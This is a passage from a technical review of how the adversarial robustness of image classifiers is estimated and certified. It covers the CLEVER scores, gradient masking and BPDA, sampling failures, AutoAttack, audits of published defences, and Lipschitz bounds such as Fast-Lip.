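Weng and colleagues answered Goodfellow in the 2018 paper that introduced the second-order score. On saturation, they replied that CLEVER always uses the scores before the softmax. This matters for defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier one and so saturates its softmax. Attackers had already defeated this defence by using the pre-softmax scores directly.

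The original CLEVER experiments support this point. Distillation raised the CIFAR network's average untargeted ℓ2 CLEVER score from 0.072 to 0.130, and the CW attack distance also rose, from 0.195 to 0.285. If the gradients had vanished, the CLEVER score would have risen to the cap. However, using the logits only avoids saturation in the softmax. Goodfellow's objection concerned sigmoid units anywhere in the network, and a saturated hidden unit also blocks the gradient of the logits.

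The reply also argues that random sampling helps against masking confined to a small neighbourhood of the input. Attackers get past such masking by adding a little random noise before following the gradient, and CLEVER likewise measures all its gradients at randomly perturbed inputs. This argument is reasonable for a flat patch much smaller than the sampling ball, but sampling doesn't help against a staircase function because it is flat almost everywhere.

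For the staircase, Weng and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised to attack defended models. A defensive transformation h usually changes its input very little, so h(x) ≈ x. BPDA therefore applies h when computing the scores but treats it as the identity function, with slope 1, when computing the gradient. To combine BPDA with CLEVER, one draws a random point x, computes h(x), and backpropagates from the scores only as far as h(x). The norm of that gradient replaces the norm of the gradient with respect to x.

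In the two-input example, the substitute gradient at the input is (−2, 0), so the estimate of L is again 2. Dividing the margin of 0.996 by this estimate gives a score of 0.498, close to the true radius of 0.5.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero, and the other was JPEG compression at 75% quality. They drew 100 random validation images, skipped the misclassified ones and used 200 batches of 1,024 points. These are the average ℓ2 scores:

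| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 22% to 28% with 3-bit colour and by 19% to 22% with JPEG. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not make the network intrinsically more robust. The result shows that BPDA prevents the false jump to the cap that a staircase would otherwise cause. The table can't confirm that the lower scores are accurate, because it gives only one attack distance for each target class and no separate distances for the transformed networks.

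Estimates from the substitute gradient are also doubtful because it measures how fast the scores change with the rounded image, whereas the true radius is a distance between original images. Rounding can amplify a change. For example, raising an 8-bit value from 31 to 32 raises its 3-bit version from 0 to 32. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and if their low bits are evenly spread, about 4,700 of them are one level below a rounding step. Raising 650 of these by one level each is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, but it moves the rounded image by 3.2. In the worst case, even a radius computed from the underlying network's exact Lipschitz constant would have to be 32 times smaller to be valid for the defended network.

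Weng and colleagues add that CLEVER is a white-box tool, meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. They think Goodfellow's concern applies to a black-box setting, in which an outsider estimates gradients by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. But backpropagation also fails on the staircase, which is why CLEVER needs BPDA.

The two sides disagree less about known masking layers than their conclusions suggest. Goodfellow had already written that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knows what removes the gradient and can work around it, for example by taking out the staircase. BPDA does this systematically, but the analyst still has to know which layer masks the gradient and have a good substitute for it. The identity function is a poor substitute for a saturated sigmoid, and masking that arises during training may not be located in any one layer. The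 reply's claim that Goodfellow's concerns can be "safely eliminated" is therefore too strong. BPDA also doesn't answer his main objection, because a score computed with it is still a sampled estimate. Luo and colleagues agree in their 2026 review, calling such methods scalable and often tight but without formal certificates.

### Wrong slopes at kinks

The reply makes its claim conditional on backpropagation working, and at the kink of a ReLU it can fail. TensorFlow uses a slope of 0 there, just as PyTorch does, according to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020). (Luo and colleagues write that PyTorch implementations often use 1, which conflicts with this and with Jordan and Dimakis.)

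Either choice is harmless for a single ReLU, because its slope is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. Errors appear when several ReLUs have their kinks at the same place. The first section described a formula for the function x whose computed slope at zero is 2 instead of 1. The computed slope can also be too small. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x too, but if each ReLU is given a slope of 0 at its kink, the computed slope at zero is 0, and the radius calculated from it is too large.

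*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives an example that is harder to spot. It computes the maximum of four numbers with two PyTorch programs that differ only in how they implement some of the ReLUs, then subtracts one result from the other. The output is always zero, but PyTorch can return a nonzero derivative. Two equal numbers are enough to show why. If both ReLUs have slope 0 at the kink, the derivative of the maximum is (½, ½). If one of them has slope 1 there, the derivative is (1, 0), so the two derivatives don't cancel when subtracted.

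Almost all choices of weights avoid such errors because they put the network in what Jordan and Dimakis call general position. Each ReLU is exactly at its kink on some set of inputs. If the inputs are d-dimensional, each of these sets must have dimension d − 1, any two may intersect only in dimension d − 2, and so on. The two ReLUs in the example above violate this condition because their kinks coincide at x = 0 in a one-dimensional input space. In a network in general position, backpropagation always returns a member of the generalized Jacobian.

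A member of the generalized Jacobian may still be the wrong one for estimating L. The two-input network is in general position, and both of its ReLUs are at their kinks at the input (0, 0). PyTorch would return a gradient of zero there, so the single-gradient ratio would be infinite, although the true radius is 1. The gradients just to the right of the input have norm 2, which would give a ratio of 1, equal to the true radius.

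Kinks affect CLEVER much less than they affect a single gradient at the input, because CLEVER uses gradients at uniformly random points, which lie on a kink with probability zero. An actual image can easily lie on one. Handwritten digits, for example, have large black backgrounds, and a unit with no bias that receives only black pixels has an input of exactly zero.

### Steep regions that random points miss

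The estimate can fail badly even with exact arithmetic, correct gradients and no masking. Consider an input with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR image, and a ReLU neuron that adds up the changes to all the coordinates with weights of +1 or −1:

z = s1·δ1 + s2·δ2 + … + s3072·δ3072.

In an ℓ∞ ball of radius R, z reaches its maximum of 3,072R only when every coordinate moves by the full R in the direction of its weight. If the neuron switches on at half that value, 1,536R, a perturbation of size R/2 is enough to reach the switching point.

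At a random point in the ball, each coordinate moves by an independent amount between −R and R, and most of the changes cancel out. Each has a variance of R²/3, so z has mean zero and a standard deviation of R·√(3,072/3) = 32R. The neuron switches on 48 standard deviations from the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, bounds the probability of reaching it by

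exp( −2·(1,536R)² / (3,072·(2R)²) ) = e^(−384),

or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. Even with 512,000 samples, the chance of switching the neuron on once is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

To see what this does to a score, take R = 0.1 and a two-class model with the margin

g = 1 − (5/3,072)·z − ReLU(z − 153.6).

While the neuron is off, the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 5, so every sample gives an estimate of L = 5. The ratio is 0.2, which is above the cap of 0.1, so the score is 0.1. But once every coordinate has moved by 0.05, the neuron switches on and the margin falls at a rate of 3,077. It reaches zero at a distance of about 0.0502, so the score is about twice the true radius.

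This model has no gradient masking. Its gradient at x0 gives the direction of the nearest adversarial examples, and a single step that moves every coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin changes the label. By following the gradient, a simple attack succeeds where half a million random samples give a false radius.

The overestimate can be much larger than a factor of two. For uniform coordinates, the probability that the neuron's pre-activation is more than k standard deviations above its mean is at most e^(−k²/2). If the neuron switches on at a tenth of its largest reachable pre-activation, k is 9.6 and each sample switches it on with probability at most about 10⁻²⁰, yet the true radius is only about R/10. For an ImageNet input, which has 150,528 coordinates, a threshold at a hundredth of the largest value is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that any of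 512,000 samples reaches it is below 1 in 10,000, so the score could be about 100 times the true radius.

The ℓ2 ball has the same problem. The points that lie more than R/2 from the centre in a given direction all fit into a smaller ball of radius √0.75·R. In 3,072 dimensions, that smaller ball has 0.75^1,536 of the original volume, or about 10⁻¹⁹². Random sampling will therefore almost never find a steep region that lies entirely among those points.

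These artificial models do not show how often trained networks have such steep regions. Nazarov and colleagues found a moderate shortfall in a trained network with only two hidden layers of 20 units, where the largest of 150,000 sampled gradients was 21% below the exact constant. They propose adaptive sampling, which repeatedly splits the input space and draws more points where gradients have been large or variable. With the same number of samples, this reduced the shortfall to 17%.

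Nazarov and colleagues' method converges to the true constant as the number of samples grows, but so does uniform sampling, which would need on the order of 10¹⁶⁷ samples in the neuron example. Splitting is also limited in high dimensions. In one of their experiments, the number of samples doubled between splits. On that schedule, 150,000 samples allow only 17 splits, each along one coordinate, so at least 767 of an input's 784 coordinates would never be split. They also warn that a badly chosen exploration setting can leave the subregion with the largest gradient unexplored for a long time.

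### What the goodness-of-fit test can detect

A good fit to the reverse Weibull distribution does not show that the distribution's end-point is a good estimate of L, although Weng and colleagues took it as evidence that it is. The model in the neuron example and an otherwise identical model without the neuron have very different values of L (3,077 for one and 5 for the other). Yet unless a sample switches the neuron on, every sampled gradient is the same for both models, and so are the batch maxima, the fitted distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test result and the final score. In that case, no test computed from the samples, however strict, can distinguish the two models.

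(The gradients in this pair of models are constant wherever the neuron is off, which leaves no spread to fit. Adding the same smoothly varying term to both margins would provide one, and the comparison would be unchanged.)

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the maximum of n samples as n grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from small batches. If a steep region has probability p, the maxima reflect it only once n is comparable to 1/p. For much smaller n, the maxima are distributed almost exactly as if the region did not exist. They may still fit a reverse Weibull distribution very closely, but its end-point is the maximum over the rest of the ball. CLEVER uses batches of 1,024 samples, so it can miss a steep region whose probability is much smaller than 1/1,024.

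Extrapolating beyond the largest sampled gradient norm can still overstate robustness, because it assumes that the distribution of norms tapers smoothly towards its maximum. When a ReLU switches on, it adds a new term to the gradient, which may raise the norm far above what the trend in the sampled values suggests.

The pass rates also look too high. At the 5% level, a calibrated test rejects about 5% of cases even when the distribution is exactly right, but this test rejected far fewer on nearly every network.

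### Scores above the attack distance

A score above the distance of a successful attack is certainly too high, and the original CLEVER tables contain many such scores. The clearest case is the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs. The table compares its average ℓ2 results with those of the same network using ordinary ReLUs.

| Target class | Score, ordinary | Score, bounded | CW distance, ordinary | CW distance, bounded |
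|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.721 | 0.833 | 1.500 | 1.337 |
| Runner-up | 0.987 | 1.583 | 1.504 | 1.404 |
| Random | 1.227 | 2.565 | 2.005 | 1.923 |
| Least likely | 1.257 | 3.312 | 2.377 | 2.349 |

In all three targeted rows, the bounded network's average score is higher than its average attack distance. For the least likely class, the average score is 3.312 and the average attack distance is 2.349, so the scores overstate the average true radius by at least 41%. Bounding the ReLUs raised the score in every row, by a factor of 2.6 in the last, but lowered the attack distance in every row. The lower attack distances don't prove that the bounded network is less robust, but they don't support the higher robustness that the scores indicate.

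Saturation is a plausible cause. A bounded ReLU is flat below zero and above its ceiling, so its gradient is zero in both regions. With R = 5, a typical sample changes each MNIST pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may push many units into these flat regions. The sampled gradients would then be smaller than those near the image. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but this network was also the only one whose score kept changing noticeably as they added batches.

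The other two average scores above the CW distance are both for the runner-up class, on networks with a single hidden layer. The score is 1.383 against a distance of 1.128 on MNIST, and 0.599 against 0.262 on CIFAR. A lower bound should normally shrink for an easier target. For the CIFAR network, the attack distance falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.673 for a random class and 0.262 for the runner-up, but the scores barely change, at 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599. The MNIST scores are almost as flat, and so are the radii from the older method based on slopes between pairs of points. The same pattern in both methods suggests that the cause may be a fault in the experiment, such as a mix-up of target classes, rather than missed steep regions, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

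Averages can also hide errors on individual images. On Inception-v3, the average scores were below the average CW distances for all three targets, even though up to 25% of the individual scores were above the attack distance. Weng and colleagues describe the differences in these cases as fairly small. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, at most 4% of scores were above the attack distance. These percentages are minimum error rates, because a score can be below the attack distance and still above the true radius.

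The goodness-of-fit test did little to reveal these overestimates. On Inception-v3, the reverse Weibull fit passed for every image. For the bounded MNIST network with the least likely class as the target, 93.3% of the fits passed. Scores are capped at 5, so the 6.7% of images whose fits failed can have added at most 0.34 to the 0.96 by which the average score exceeded the average attack distance. At least 0.62 must therefore come from images whose fits passed.

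## Using attacks to bound the radius from above

An attack tests a claimed radius by looking for a counterexample. If a method reports that every input within 0.1 of an image has the same label, one input at distance 0.06 with a different label proves the claim false. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the classifier on it and measuring its distance from the image in the stated norm, so the refutation doesn't depend on how the attacker found it.

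An attack can take very little computation. The 3,072-coordinate model in the previous section has a CLEVER score of 0.1. Moving every coordinate by 0.06 in the direction that lowers the margin takes the margin from 1 to about −30, so one gradient and one run of the model are enough to show that 0.1 is not a safe radius.

### What each attack optimises

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches a ball of fixed radius ε, known as the budget. It tries to maximise a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_c, where p_c is the softmax probability of the correct class c. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

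x_(k+1) = P( x_k + η·sign(∇loss(x_k)) ),

where η is the step size and P moves the result back to the nearest valid input in the ball. The search starts at the original input or at a random point near it, and each step takes one run of the network and one round of backpropagation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. PGD does not look for the nearest misclassified input, so the upper bound it gives may be far above the true radius.

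Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The CW attack combines perturbation size and the margin in one objective and follows its gradient. DeepFool and FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) instead approximate the margin as linear, move to the point where this linear approximation reaches zero, and repeat. Both methods need the gradients of the scores, not of a loss.

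On a linear margin, the length of that first move is the single-gradient ratio, g(x0)/‖∇g(x0)‖. In the two-input network, the ratio at (0, 0.5) is about 1.06, and the move leads to (0.75, 1.25), where the two classes tie. The true radius is 1, so 1.06 is too large to be a safe radius, but it is a valid upper bound because the inputs just past (0.75, 1.25) have label B.

### The AutoAttack ensemble

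PGD often fails on models that are not robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

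The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient,

(p_c − 1)·∇f_c + Σ p_j·∇f_j,

where the sum runs over the rival classes j. As p_c approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero, and rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any labels. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost every gradient entry was zero, and that simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more successful.

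They also proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. It takes the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, reverses the sign, and divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune, combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square Attack and counts an input as non-robust if any of the four succeeds.

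| Component | What it looks for | Gradient it needs | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | highest loss within the budget | loss | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | highest DLR loss for each of 9 target classes | loss | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | smallest perturbation that reaches each of 9 target classes | margin | 59 points |
| Square Attack | best loss within the budget, by random search | none | 70 points |

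The last column gives the largest amount, across models, by which robust accuracy under each component exceeded robust accuracy under the best attack on the same model. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. Each of the three weaker components did far worse than the best attack on at least one model. On one defence, FAB left robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as the model's accuracy without any attack, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

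Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack.

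### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are correctly classified and robust at a given radius. Robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on the same share, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples.

In the two-input network, for example, both ReLUs are off at (−1, 0) and the gradient is zero. PGD started there with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 never moves, although the label changes just past (1, 0), at a distance of 2. A random start would often solve this, but extra effort doesn't always help.

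In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make attacks fail. For each of 26 small networks, they chose ten inputs and planted a counterexample near a corner of each input's ℓ∞ ball, with every coordinate moved by at least 98% of the budget. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify the planted points by only a tiny margin. The other part trained it to resist PGD everywhere else, using perturbations from up to 300 recent rounds of training.

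AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each both missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, even though the inputs had only 10 to 75 coordinates. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the counterexamples were on average within 0.00026 and 0.00073 of a correctly classified point, so the misclassified regions are very thin in at least one direction. A very long search can therefore fail inside a ball that contains a known adversarial example, but these networks don't show how common such thin regions are after ordinary training.

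### The 2018 audit of obfuscated gradients

The best-known check of published defences is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed, without certificates, that all nine withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's design. The paper's new attacks circumvented six of these seven completely and one partly.

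The defences obscured their gradients in different ways, and each needed its own attack:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because of a step such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into a string of zeros and ones. Its designers' own attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. An attack using BPDA, the substitute gradient described earlier, left 0%.
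- *Stochastic gradients* change from run to run because the defence is random. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), reduced this to 0%.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, again with BPDA.

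Accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9% for the six fully circumvented defences. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The remaining two defences trained their networks on adversarial examples, and the audit did not reduce their claimed robustness. One of them, the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which AutoAttack lowered only to 44% two years later.

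### Defences that passed standard attacks

The pattern continued after 2018. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that gradient-free search alone is often enough to break a defence.

The recent defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy resolutions, and had resisted several state-of-the-art attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) traced part of this resistance to severe gradient masking. Their adapted attacks cut the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The first version of their report had overstated the damage because a bug produced perturbations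 ten times larger than the budget. The distance between an attack's result and the original input therefore needs to be checked, as it does for any other counterexample.

Defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, have been hard to evaluate because differentiating through all the steps takes a lot of memory. Evaluators often used BPDA as a substitute for the true gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that attacks using BPDA can be much weaker than attacks using the true gradient. With true gradients and averaging over the randomness, two purification defences fell to 33.48% and 24.06% robust accuracy, well below the figures reported with BPDA, and a third defence, also evaluated with BPDA, fell to 0%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found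 lower robustness than originally claimed when it used exact gradients. It questions AutoAttack's reliability on these defences, since the version meant for random models has sometimes done worse than the standard one.

*Keep It Real* (2025), a newer evaluation, found mixed results for defences that compress and reconstruct the image. The Hyperprior model resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under gradient-free attacks and BPDA. A model designed to produce realistic reconstructions kept most of its accuracy under all the attacks. The true gradient gave the best or nearly the best attack on this model, as expected if its gradients are useful, although a BPDA attack sometimes did better at a budget of 16/255.

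Masking can also depend on training settings. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, describes work attributing overestimated robustness in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to masking triggered by certain hyperparameters. The review concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking in every kind of system.

### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that an attack cannot rely on a model's gradients, each a result that a properly working attack should not produce.

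*Gradient-free search beats gradient search.* An attacker with the gradient also has everything a gradient-free attacker uses, so an informative gradient should not make the search worse.

*A larger budget does not raise the success rate.* The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, and usually many more. A success rate that stays flat over a large increase in the budget suggests that the search is stuck.

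*An unbounded attack falls short of 100%.* With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so an adversarial example exists for any model that recognises more than one class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, found this sign in a 20-layer ResNet, where one iterative attack left 16% robust accuracy even though its budget let every pixel take any value.

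Two other signs are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, and that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. In both cases, the simpler search does better because the gradient search has failed.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports the following robust accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes by comparing scores at nearby points.

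| Defence | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 68.0 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

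Adversarial Interpolation shows all three signs, though SPSA's lead over PGD is too small to mean much alone. Doubling the budget barely helped PGD, and the unbounded attack left accuracy at 4%. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy 34.5 points further than PGD did. Feature Scatter has a similar gap between PGD and AutoAttack, but the unbounded attack succeeded on every input. The model with gradient clipping shows none of the three signs, yet its robust accuracy was 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

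The absence of these signs is therefore not evidence that gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that add random noise. Researchers had begun to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case.

### Measuring the degree of masking

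Gomes wanted a cheap measure of how much a model masks its gradients, instead of a yes-or-no checklist. He proposed five metrics, each averaged over test images:

- *Gradient norm:* the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient at the image.
- *FGSM–PGD cosine similarity:* how closely the single-step perturbation points in the same direction as the one PGD finds (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular).
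- *PGD collinearity:* the cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at consecutive steps, which is low when PGD keeps changing course.
- *Linearisation error:* the relative error when a linear approximation at the image predicts the winning score at a perturbed image.
- *Robustness information:* the cosine similarity between the margin's gradient at the image and at the nearby boundary point that DeepFool finds.

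He tested them on 25 ResNet-type models for CIFAR-10, three of which were undefended. He had classified six of the defended models as masked, based on the attack results. The ranges below are compiled from his individual results, at a budget of 8/255 where one applies.

| Metric | 6 masked models | 16 other defended models | 3 undefended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
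| FGSM–PGD cosine similarity | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Linearisation error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.1–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Robustness information | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

Gomes considers FGSM–PGD cosine similarity and PGD collinearity the best metrics. Both separate the masked models from the other defended ones, as does linearisation error. Robustness information did worst, possibly because it depends on how well DeepFool works on each model.

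These results are weaker evidence than the clean separation suggests. Gomes identified masking partly by a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, and judged the metrics by how well they tracked that gap. FGSM–PGD cosine similarity measures almost the same disagreement, so some of the correlation is built in. The metrics also fail to separate masked models from ordinary undefended ones, whose gradients change direction just as quickly. They rely on PGD finding a good direction, so they can't be trusted where masking defeats PGD too. On a staircase function, for instance, both gradients are zero and the cosine similarity is undefined. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so each new architecture needs a robust model for comparison. The manuscript still contains drafting notes, including a doubt about part of the reasoning.

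### Gradient ascent on the gradient norm

A similar search can look for a large Lipschitz constant instead of a different label. It starts at a point in the ball and uses gradient ascent to increase the dual norm of the margin's gradient, projecting back onto the ball after each step as PGD does. The norm of any valid gradient along the way is a lower bound on L, just as a sampled norm is. A search that starts from random samples and keeps the largest norm can't do worse than those samples. In high dimensions it usually does better, because it can move towards regions that random points almost never reach. However, each step takes more computation than a sample because it has to differentiate a gradient.

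*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) notes that the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region. Its norm is therefore flat almost everywhere, so plain ascent has no direction to follow. One solution is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation when choosing the direction, then measure the gradient norm on the original network.

A direct calculation shows that this works on the 3,072-coordinate model. With the smooth function 10·ln(1 + e^(u/10)) in place of ReLU(u), the gradient norm increases in the direction that switches the neuron on. One signed step of 0.1 from the centre reaches a corner of the ball, where the original network's gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 3,077, compared with 5 from random sampling.

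Ascent can still miss the maximum. Suppose the margin has another term, −2·ReLU(−z − 230), which is active only once the coordinates have moved about three-quarters of the way towards the opposite corner. The true constant is now 6,139, but the smoothed slope at the centre still points towards the first neuron, so the search ends at 3,077. Random restarts don't help, because z has a standard deviation of only 3.2 across random points in this ball, and the smoothed slope points towards the first neuron at all of them.

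A large gradient norm is also weaker evidence about the true radius than a successful attack. Dividing the margin by a lower bound on L gives an upper bound on g(x0)/L for that ball. In the original one-neuron model, this bound is 1/3,077, or about 0.0003, although the true radius is about 0.0502. Because the true L may be larger than the lower bound, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) pairs its lower bound from sampled gradients with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, an upper bound that is valid but usually very loose.

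## Proving an upper bound by tracking which neurons can switch

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is the simplest proved upper bound on L. It holds because, as Luo and colleagues prove, when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so its constant is 1. A linear layer's constant is the operator norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector in the chosen norm. Multiplying the operator norms therefore gives a bound for the whole network, valid in every ball. Szegedy and colleagues used this bound in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples.

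### What the product ignores

For ℓ∞, the operator norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. The margin of the two-input network is

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The second has the single row (−1, −1), so its norm is also 2. The product is 4. At (0.5, 0), the margin is 1, so the certificate is 0.25, half the true radius of 0.5.

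The first layer reaches its factor of 2 when, for example, x1 and x2 both rise by δ, which raises x1 + x2 by 2δ but leaves x1 − x2 unchanged. The second layer reaches its factor of 2 only when both hidden neurons change by the same amount in the same direction. No input change of size δ raises both by 2δ, so the margin cannot fall at a rate of 4. The product is exact only if each layer's worst direction lines up with the next layer's, and every extra layer adds another such condition.

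The product also counts every neuron as on. Near (−1, 0), both ReLUs are off and the margin is constant, but the product is still 4. A tighter bound requires knowing which neurons can be on in the ball.

### Sorting the neurons

A neuron's pre-activation is the number it passes to its ReLU. Within a ball of radius R around x0, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation changes from its value at x0 by at most R times the dual norm of the neuron's weights. In the example with R = 1 in ℓ∞, both pre-activations are 0.5 at x0 and can change by up to 2, so both range from −1.5 to 2.5.

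If the lower end of a neuron's range is at least zero, the neuron is always on and acts as a linear function. If the upper end is at most zero, it is always off and can be deleted. A neuron whose range includes both negative and positive values is unstable, and only unstable neurons leave the gradient uncertain. The choice of R matters here too, since both neurons in the example are unstable at R = 1 but would be always on at R = 0.25.

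Deeper layers are harder because their inputs have already passed through unstable ReLUs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. If the pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

u/(u − l)·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l).

For the range from −1.5 to 2.5, the lower and upper lines are 0.625z and 0.625(z + 1.5). Substituting such lines layer by layer bounds every later neuron above and below by linear functions of the input. The dual norm then gives the minimum and maximum of these functions over the input ball. The resulting ranges may be wider than the true ones, so some stable neurons may count as unstable. This can raise the bound on L, but the bound remains valid.

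### Fast-Lip: one gradient coordinate at a time

Fast-Lip, an algorithm from the same paper, turns the three sets of neurons into a bound on L. With one hidden layer, the slope of the margin along input coordinate k is

∂g/∂x_k = Σ v_r·a_r·w_rk,

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons r, w_rk is the weight from input k to neuron r, v_r is the weight from neuron r to the margin, and a_r is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Trying every on–off pattern would take 2^m calculations for m unstable neurons. For a single coordinate, however, the signs of the products v_r·w_rk reveal the worst pattern immediately:

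1. Add up v_r·w_rk over the always-on neurons. The always-off neurons contribute nothing.
2. For the upper end of the slope, add the positive products of the unstable neurons. For the lower end, add the negative ones instead.
3. Keep the larger absolute value of the two ends as M_k.
4. Repeat for every input coordinate, and take the dual norm of the vector M as the bound on L.

In the example, the slope along x1 is −a1 − a2, which lies between −2 and 0, so M_1 = 2. The slope along x2 is −a1 + a2, which lies between −1 and 1, so M_2 = 1. For ℓ∞, the dual norm adds the two, giving a bound of 3 and a certificate of 1/3, or about 0.333. This is better than the 0.25 from the product bound but below the true value of 0.5.

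All of the remaining slack comes from step 4. The slope along x1 has size 2 only when both neurons are on, and then the slope along x2 is zero. The slope along x2 has size 1 only when exactly one neuron is on, and then the slope along x1 also has size 1. The two sizes never add up to more than 2, but the bound combines a 2 from one pattern with a 1 from another.

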